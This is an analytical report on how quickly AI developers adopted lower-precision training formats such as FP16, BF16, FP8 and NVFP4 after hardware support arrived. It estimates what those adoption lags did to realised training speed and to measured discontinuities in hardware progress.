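FP16 and BF16 both gained some early users in their first two years, were used in half of the models around year three, and became the default within five years. Epoch AI expects FP8 could be the standard by around 2028 if it follows the same pattern, and thinks 4-bit training may come next, but regards stability as an open problem.

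Epoch AI probably measures each cycle from when a format begins to appear in models, though its published description does not define the starting event. In May 2025 it placed BF16 near the end of a four-year cycle, which puts the start in about 2021. That is well after TPU v2 and a year after the A100, but it fits PyTorch's first support for BF16 on GPUs. For FP8, counting back four or five years from 2028 gives 2023 or 2024, when Inflection-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared, rather than 2022, when the H100 first shipped.

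If so, "year three" understates the lag behind the hardware. BF16 would have reached half of known models in about 2024, roughly four years after the A100 and seven after TPU v2. This estimate is inferred from two rounded statements, so it is too imprecise to fill the empty cells in the table.

Nobody seems to have published a newer count, although the data for one may exist. DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's model database, last updated on 19 March 2026, has a field for each model's numerical format.

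### Undisclosed formats

The share of models that used BF16 could fall within a wide range, because some models have no format label. Suppose Epoch AI could identify the format of a third of the models released in some year, and half of those used BF16. The true share would then be between a sixth, if none of the unlabeled models used BF16, and five-sixths, if all of them did.

The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme. The leading laboratories probably adopted low-precision arithmetic sooner than the survey's curve indicates, because they disclose little and early adopters tend to be the larger runs. Nobody outside them knows how much sooner, and a laboratory that disclosed little may also have been cautious about adopting it.

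Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) say in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that they are unsure when 8-bit training became widespread, and that developers usually do not report the precision they train in. They therefore measured the growth of AI supercomputers in 16-bit operations. Using each chip's fastest format would have made systems from the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice.

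How much developers disclose also affects which run later researchers treat as the first. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3 as the first successful industrial-scale use of FP8 training. Inflection AI had already announced an FP8 model, but its announcement included only one sentence about the format.

### Which cause held back which format

Developers may have waited because they did not own the new chips, the software was not ready, the first chips had flaws, or they feared a failure late in a long training run. The importance of each cause varied by format.

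| Format | Too few chips | Software not ready | Flaws in the first chips | Fear of late failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Until about 2019 | Main cause | Yes, in the P100 | Some |
| BF16 on GPUs | Main cause | Delayed PyTorch users | None known | A reason to adopt it |
| FP8 | Main cause until about 2024 | Library early, full public recipe late | Yes, in Hopper | Important |
| NVFP4 | Probably, but no figures | Small | None known | Probably the main cause |

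Pilz and colleagues come closest to dating when each chip became common. Between 2019 and 2021, V100s made up more than 90% of the installed performance in their dataset. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and H100s made up more than half of total performance by July 2024, 21 months after the first H100 systems shipped.

These dates fit the adoption of BF16 well. V100s had no BF16 circuits, so the format offered no extra speed on most of the installed performance in 2020, whatever the software. The A100 had overtaken the V100 by 2023, around a year before the estimated half-way date for BF16 adoption. Hardware ownership explains less of the later history of FP16, because V100s were almost universal in large systems by 2019, yet some widely used toolkits still trained in FP32 by default years later.

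Inflection AI was first to use FP8 because it had access to chips. It reported a cluster of more than 3,500 H100s in June 2023 (*Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf*, 2023), eight months after the first systems shipped, and announced its FP8 model five months later. Getting and installing the chips may therefore have taken up most of its 13-month lag.

Having H100s, which support FP8, was not enough for Meta to adopt the format. It trained Llama 3.1 on H100s in BF16, as the web page *low precision training* notes, and moved to FP8 only with Llama 4.

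The July 2024 date is probably too early for the world as a whole, because the dataset overrepresents H100s. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 20% to 37% of all H100s, but about 12% of A100s and under 4% of Google's TPUs.

FP16 depended on software more than any later format. The blog post *the state of fp8 training* (2025) attributes the widespread use of FP16 on V100s and A100s to loss scaling. Until July 2020, PyTorch users had to write a loss scaler or install one separately.

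BF16 was much easier to adopt. Lemieux and Overton describe it as a drop-in replacement for FP32 that requires no change to the training algorithm. A machine without BF16 circuits can also pad BF16 values with zeros and multiply them in FP32, so a team could test a model in the format before buying new chips. PyTorch nevertheless took 17 months to support BF16 on the A100, which shows that a major library's release schedule can delay the use of even an easy format.

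Nvidia released its FP8 library within about three months of the first H100 systems, so a missing library cannot explain the FP8 lag. Software did limit FP8 use in a narrower way. *MOSS* (2025) reports that most training frameworks, including Megatron and DeepSpeed, still used BF16 by default for language models, and teams that never consider which format to use end up with the default.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) blame the slow spread of FP8 on the lack of a comprehensive open-source recipe, but they had a reason to stress this gap because their paper, *InfiR2*, offers such a recipe. Their explanation also fits very large runs better than moderate ones, since DeepL switched a 544-GPU cluster to FP8 using Transformer Engine's default settings.

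A PyTorch post describes a more gradual adoption of FP8. PyTorch developers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in FP8 and compared it with a BF16 run. IBM Research planned to use FP8 first for small experiments on training data, and only later for a larger model to test the method end to end.

Industry standards do not seem to have caused much delay. AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta and Nvidia agreed on a common FP8 specification in mid-2023, before Inflection-2 appeared. Nvidia helped write the standard for 4-bit blocks and then built its own variant, NVFP4, without waiting for others to adopt it. Standards probably matter more to makers of competing chips, whose customers want to move models between machines.

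**Flaws in the first chips.** The first chips to support FP16 and FP8 lacked features developers needed. The P100 lacked FP32 sums, and Hopper lacked precise sums and block scaling. Nvidia dealt with these problems in later generations. The A100 had no comparable problem with BF16, and BF16 on GPUs was first used in a training run after one of the shorter lags.

FP8 was usable despite Hopper's flaws. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) lists Nvidia's own Nemotron-H models and Llama 4 among the models trained in FP8. Nvidia used one scale factor per tensor for Nemotron-H, the approach DeepSeek had abandoned, but both developers reported needing to keep a few Transformer blocks in higher precision.

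The flaws seem to have added engineering work and reduced accuracy somewhat, more than they limited speed. With its April 2025 software, NVIDIA measured FP8 training on H100s at 1.30 times the speed of BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.53 times for the 405-billion-parameter one. On Blackwell, whose Tensor Cores have built-in block scaling, MXFP8 was only 1.28 to 1.37 times as fast as BF16. The newer hardware's benefit was in training loss, which followed BF16 closely with MXFP8, while scaling whole tensors gave slightly larger fluctuations.

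DeepSeek had to program its fine-grained scaling in software, and *low precision training* cites an Nvidia estimate that this gave a 38% speed-up over BF16. DeepSeek-V3 also came out at about the time Blackwell began to ship in volume. Teams without DeepSeek's engineers had good reason to wait for chips that did the scaling in hardware.

**Failures late in a run.** A short test cannot rule out a late failure, and a successful long run on a smaller model is only limited evidence that a larger one will succeed. Nvidia reported no divergence for *Nemotron 3 Super*, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, trained with the same 4-bit recipe, diverged at around 16 trillion tokens. The 4-bit format may not have caused the divergence. The activations passed between layers also varied more in size across the network in Ultra, by four orders of magnitude compared with three in Super.

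Warning signs can also be hard to interpret. Nvidia trained its smaller Nemotron 3 Nano in both formats and found about as many zero gradients after one trillion tokens in NVFP4 as after 25 trillion in BF16. One trillion tokens of training is too little to show whether NVFP4 reaches a harmless state sooner or goes on to a level that BF16 training never reaches.

A simple calculation helps to put the risk of divergence in proportion. Suppose that FP8 makes a run 1.28 times as fast, that it fails with probability *p*, and that a failure appears only at the very end and forces the team to start again in BF16. If the BF16 run takes one unit of time, the expected time for a team that tries FP8 first is

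1/1.28 + *p*

This is less than 1 as long as *p* is below 22%. At a speed-up of 1.53, the threshold rises to 35%. Most failures would waste less time than this, because a team can usually restart from a recent checkpoint.

A team that cared only about computing time should therefore have tried FP8 unless it thought a total failure fairly likely. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time, the harm of a delayed release, and the risk of ending up with a slightly worse model, which a developer may never detect without an equally long BF16 run for comparison. These factors probably did more than the fear of divergence to keep teams that already had H100s on BF16.

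For BF16, the same fear worked in the opposite direction, since BigScience moved to the format after its FP16 trials had diverged.

### Google and Nvidia as their own customers

Google did not have to wait for another company's chips or libraries, so its 29-month lag before T5 mostly reflects how few people trained models with billions of parameters before 2019.

The TPU dates also rest on weaker evidence. The volunteer-compiled *Model pre-training precision database* infers the format from the chip for Google's T5 and MobileBERT, and lists the multilingual mT5 as "most likely same as t5". When the format is inferred from the chip, the lag to first use measures only how soon someone trained a large model on that chip, and a team that had TPUs but avoided BF16 would be recorded as using it. EleutherAI did make such a choice, according to the same database, which lists one of its GPT-Neo models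 as trained in BF16 and another in FP32.

Nvidia is a special case because it took part in the first large public run of every format on its GPUs. It trained Megatron-LM and Nemotron 3 Super itself, trained MT-NLG with Microsoft, and helped Inflection AI build its cluster. The dates of these runs show how quickly a format can work when the chip maker's engineers are involved.

Developers without that advantage took longer, with lags of 26 months for both BLOOM and DeepSeek-V3. No developer outside Nvidia appears to have disclosed a large pretraining run in NVFP4 by early October 2026, about 22 months after Blackwell began to ship in volume.

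## Whether the lags turned hardware steps into gradual ramps

Peak throughput rises in steps because a chip either has fast circuits for a format or lacks them. Developers adopt a new format at different times over several years, so the average speed of training may rise gradually. A forecaster who sees a doubling on an Nvidia data sheet should then spread it over several years instead of adding it all at the launch date. Whether that is right depends on how much of each speedup remained when developers used the format in training runs, and on which developers the average includes.

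### The adoption-share model

Suppose every chip runs at speed 1 in the old format and at speed *s* in the new one, and developers have switched a share *a* of all chip time to the new format. Average throughput is then

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *s*

Adoption shares of 10%, 50% and 90% in years one, three and five roughly match the curve Epoch AI found for the 16-bit formats. The table applies these shares to a format that doubles theoretical speed and to one that makes training 1.33 times as fast, the gain NVIDIA measured for FP8 on its B200 GPUs.

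| Year | Share of chip time in the new format | Average throughput, *s* = 2 | Average throughput, *s* = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.90 | 1.30 |

With *s* = 2, average throughput grows by about 17% a year between years one and three, and by about 13% a year after that. With the measured gain, it grows by about 6% a year. Chip performance at 16-bit precision improves by 36% a year anyway, and compounding that with the 6% from adoption gives about 44% a year. Few forecasters would notice the difference in noisy data.

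The share *a* has to be a share of chip time. If developers have instead moved half of the operations to a format that is twice as fast, the average is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) = 1.33, not 1.5, because the fast chips need less time to do their half. Epoch AI's survey counts models, so it measures neither share. It also labels a mixed-precision run by its short format, however many layers stayed in a longer one, so *s* has to include the slowdown from those layers.

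For BF16 on Nvidia GPUs, the model has nothing to smooth, because *s* was 1 for a team moving from FP16 on the A100.

### From rated to realised speed

Nvidia's Blackwell measurements implied that about half of a BF16 run goes on matrix multiplication. In general, if that fraction is *p* and a new format makes the multiplications *s* times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

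When *p* is one half, each new format speeds up training less than the one before. Once FP8 has halved the time spent on multiplication, multiplication takes up a third of the run, so doubling its speed again makes the run only 20% faster.

The fraction of training time that lower precision speeds up varies a good deal between runs. The measured gains imply about 0.44 for Microsoft's 175-billion-parameter test with Transformer Engine, 0.67 for DeepL's move to FP8, and 0.75 for the early FP16 runs on V100s, which ran about three times faster when the peak speedup was eightfold.

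The formula leaves out several costs and benefits:

- **Conversion and scaling.** The software has to find scale factors and convert numbers between formats. If this took 5% of the original run time, a measured gain of 1.33 would imply that *p* was about 0.6, not 0.5.
- **Memory.** Memory savings speed up the part of the run that the formula treats as fixed, and they differ between formats. NVIDIA's breakdown lists two FP8 copies of each weight, which together fill as much memory as one BF16 copy, but only one 4-bit copy. This helps to explain why only the 4-bit run could double its micro-batch.
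- **Exempted layers.** Narayan and colleagues describe an earlier version of unit scaling that kept two kinds of linear layer in BF16. In a standard Transformer block the four attention projections cost one unit each and the two feed-forward layers cost four units each, 12 in all. The exempted layers, one of each type, cost five units, or 41.7%. Even if linear layers took up the entire run, FP8 could then speed it up by at most 1.41 times.

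The rest of the training run also speeds up less from one chip to the next. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, 2026) found that FP16 performance in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double.

 

### Delayed steps

Average throughput across the field can rise smoothly even when each developer's throughput jumps. DeepL got its 50% gain when it moved its existing code to FP8 on a cluster it already had. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in BF16 and Llama 4 in FP8, so any gain came between two generations of models. Throughput can also keep rising after the switch. On another training setup, DeepL and Nvidia gained a further 25% from 15 months of tuning FP8, or about 20% a year.

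These jumps at individual companies average out in the total compute used for training worldwide. But only a few companies train the largest models, so their average still rises in steps. If five companies had equal compute and one of them switched to FP8 each year, the group's average would rise by about 7% of its starting level at each switch. For the capability of the single best model, only one company's switch matters, so the smoothing argument fails.

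Software that arrives late can speed up chips that customers have already installed. H100s made up more than half of the total performance in Pilz's dataset 21 months after the first systems shipped. If every owner had used FP8 from the first day, average peak throughput would have climbed as the chips were delivered. If usable software had arrived only in month 21 and every owner had installed it at once, the average would have jumped from 1 to 1.5 in a single step. A software lag on its own therefore makes the rise sharper, while slow chip deliveries and owners switching at different times make it smoother.

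FP16 came closest to a delayed step of this kind. When PyTorch added automatic mixed precision in July 2020, V100s made up more than 90% of the installed performance in the same dataset, and FP16 could make training about three times as fast. Nearly every large system could have sped up within weeks. But expert teams had been training in FP16 since 2018, and the translation toolkit Sockeye still trained in FP32 by default in 2022, so developers spread the change over at least four years.

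FP8 fits the pattern of a delayed step less well, because Nvidia's library arrived within about three months of the chip. DeepSeek's public recipe did not come until December 2024, and BF16 was still the usual choice in 2025.

Conditions now allow 4-bit training to spread in a delayed step. Blackwell's share of the AI chip spending that Epoch AI tracks rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to about 60% three quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. NVIDIA's training library lets users switch between BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 with one configuration setting, without changing the model's code. If other developers came to trust the 4-bit recipe, they could quickly speed up training on a very large number of installed chips. The speedup would be at most about 1.59 times for a team still on BF16 and 1.2 times for a team on FP8, before counting any extra tokens needed to close the loss gap.

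Hardware steps can reach buyers quite abruptly. In the same sales data, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so an H100 scores the same in BF16 (1,000 trillion operations × 16 bits) as in FP8 (2,000 trillion × 8 bits). Most of the later growth therefore came from better chips, which developers could use in BF16 without any format lag.

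A smaller part of the trend seems to come from 4-bit ratings. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. That ratio fits the GB300's 4-bit speed (15 quadrillion operations per second × 4 bits), while its BF16 speed would give about 130 times. So the trend already seems to include a format in which almost nobody outside Nvidia has disclosed a large training run.

Undisclosed runs are the hardest objection to judge. If one laboratory trains a model with 10 units of compute using FP8, and nine others train models with 1 unit each in other formats, FP8 accounts for 10% of the models and 53% of the compute. Epoch AI's finding that early adopters tend to be large for their year suggests a similar pattern, as does Inflection-2, which used about 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 is a counterexample, since Meta had chips that supported FP8 and still chose BF16. The ramp in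 compute was probably earlier and steeper than the ramp in models, but the size of the difference is unknown. An early, secret switch would also have brought the same gain of 1.3 to 1.5 times as a public one.

### Measuring the steps in years of progress

Whether a step counts as large depends on how fast the technology was already improving. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures jumps against the earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years that trend would have needed to make the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. If a measure had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at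 least a hundred "large".

For exponential growth at a yearly rate *g*, an improvement by a factor *R* over *t* years gives a discontinuity of

ln *R* / ln(1 + *g*) − *t*

At Epoch AI's rate of 36% a year for 16-bit chip performance, the 2.3 years of progress in a doubling are far below ten even if every developer adopted the format on the day the chip shipped. New formats also tend to arrive with new chips, which makes the combined steps larger. The table takes the fastest training format of each chip, with speeds in trillions of operations per second and Epoch AI's release dates:

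| Step | Speed before and after | Years of progress at 36% a year | Years elapsed | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 in FP32 to P100 in FP16 | 6.8 to 21 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 3.3 years |
| P100 in FP16 to V100 in FP16 | 21 to 120 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 4.5 years |
| V100 in FP16 to A100 in BF16 | 120 to 310 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 years |
| A100 in BF16 to H100 in FP8 | 310 to 1,980 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 years |
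| H100 in FP8 to GB200 in NVFP4 | 1,980 to 10,000 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 years |

The largest jump came from the V100's Tensor Cores, and the format did not change in that step. None of the five reaches half the threshold.

The length of the V100 step in years depends on the trend used to measure it. Epoch AI has also described raw operations per second as growing by around 20% a year, with tensor cores and short formats adding more. At that slower rate, the V100 step would equal 8.4 years of growth. It would exceed ten years only if the earlier trend had been below about 17% a year. At Del Sozzo's 1.43-year doubling time, or about 62% a year, it would equal 2.4 years.

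A short flat stretch can mislead the test. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then doubled in the following year. Taking the 6% rate as the trend would make the doubling a discontinuity of almost 11 years. Against the 49% a year that Epoch AI fits to the whole period from 2023 to 2025, the doubling is less than a year ahead of the trend. AI Impacts guards against this error by asking separately whether a jump clearly departs from a well-established trend, and a year and a half of sales data is hardly enough to establish one.

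Comparing formats on a single chip gives bigger numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that tensor cores ran on average about 8 times as fast in FP16 and 13 times as fast in 8-bit integers as the same chips did in FP32. It equated the gains from short formats with three to nine years of progress. On the H100, the 8-bit integer speed was about 30 times the FP32 speed, equivalent to about 11 years of progress. But no large developer went directly from FP32 to 8 bits. Each format was already in use, or close to it, when the next one arrived, and this sequence probably did as much as the adoption lags to keep the steps small.

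Realised gains reduce the steps further:

| Format, compared on the same chip | Rated gain | Years of progress | Measured gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 over FP32, V100 | 8× | 6.8 | About 3× | 3.6 |
| BF16 over FP16, A100 | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| FP8 over BF16, H100 | 2× | 2.3 | 1.28× to 1.53× | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| NVFP4 over BF16, Blackwell | 4× | 4.5 | 1.59× | 1.5 |

A lag reduces them further, because the test subtracts elapsed time. A team that bought H100s in October 2022, trained in BF16 and switched to FP8 in December 2024 would have made about one year of progress in just over two years, which puts it behind the trend.

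The steps look smaller still next to the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a gain of 1.33 times equals about two months of growth, and even the threefold gain from FP16 equals only about eight months.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found a similar contrast between ratings and results in other technologies. It covered 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them had a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. Jumps were common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship (13 of 16 trends), and rarer in measures closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton one person could gin in a day (2 of 6). Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per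 unit of weight, but did not clearly improve the energy bought per dollar. A chip's peak throughput in a particular format is a single feature, while the time a whole run takes is closer to the purpose. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but the chip data fit the pattern.

### An eightfold gain over ten years

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also estimates what lower precision contributed over a longer period. The power needed for frontier training only doubles each year while training compute grows about fourfold, and Epoch AI attributes the difference to a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency over ten years, an eightfold improvement from lower-precision formats and a fourfold increase in the length of runs. Together these multiply to 384, or about 1.8 times a year over a decade, which is close to the twofold yearly gap between compute and power growth. Spread over ten years,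 the eightfold gain is about 23% a year, or 0.3 of the two doublings a year in training compute.

The eightfold estimate probably rests on rated speeds, since FP16 on tensor cores also averages eight times the speed of FP32 in Epoch AI's 2023 study. The measured gains in the table above, threefold from FP16 and 1.28 to 1.53 times from FP8, multiply to only about 4 to 4.5 times, or roughly 15% a year.

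Neither yearly figure shows that the gain was gradual, because a single eightfold step in the middle of the decade would give the same 23% average. The V100 nominally offered such a step in 2017. Evidence for a ramp has to come from the dates when developers switched, which for FP16 range from 2018 to at least 2022.

Extending the 23% into the future would also be a mistake because formats have already gone from 32 bits to 4, which is three halvings, and only two more would bring them to a single bit. Epoch AI expected in August 2025 that the move to lower precision would keep adding to energy efficiency, and the adoption of FP8 and NVFP4 still leaves room for that. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress, for comparing FP16 speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. They say this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress and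 relies on a kind of improvement that cannot plausibly continue.
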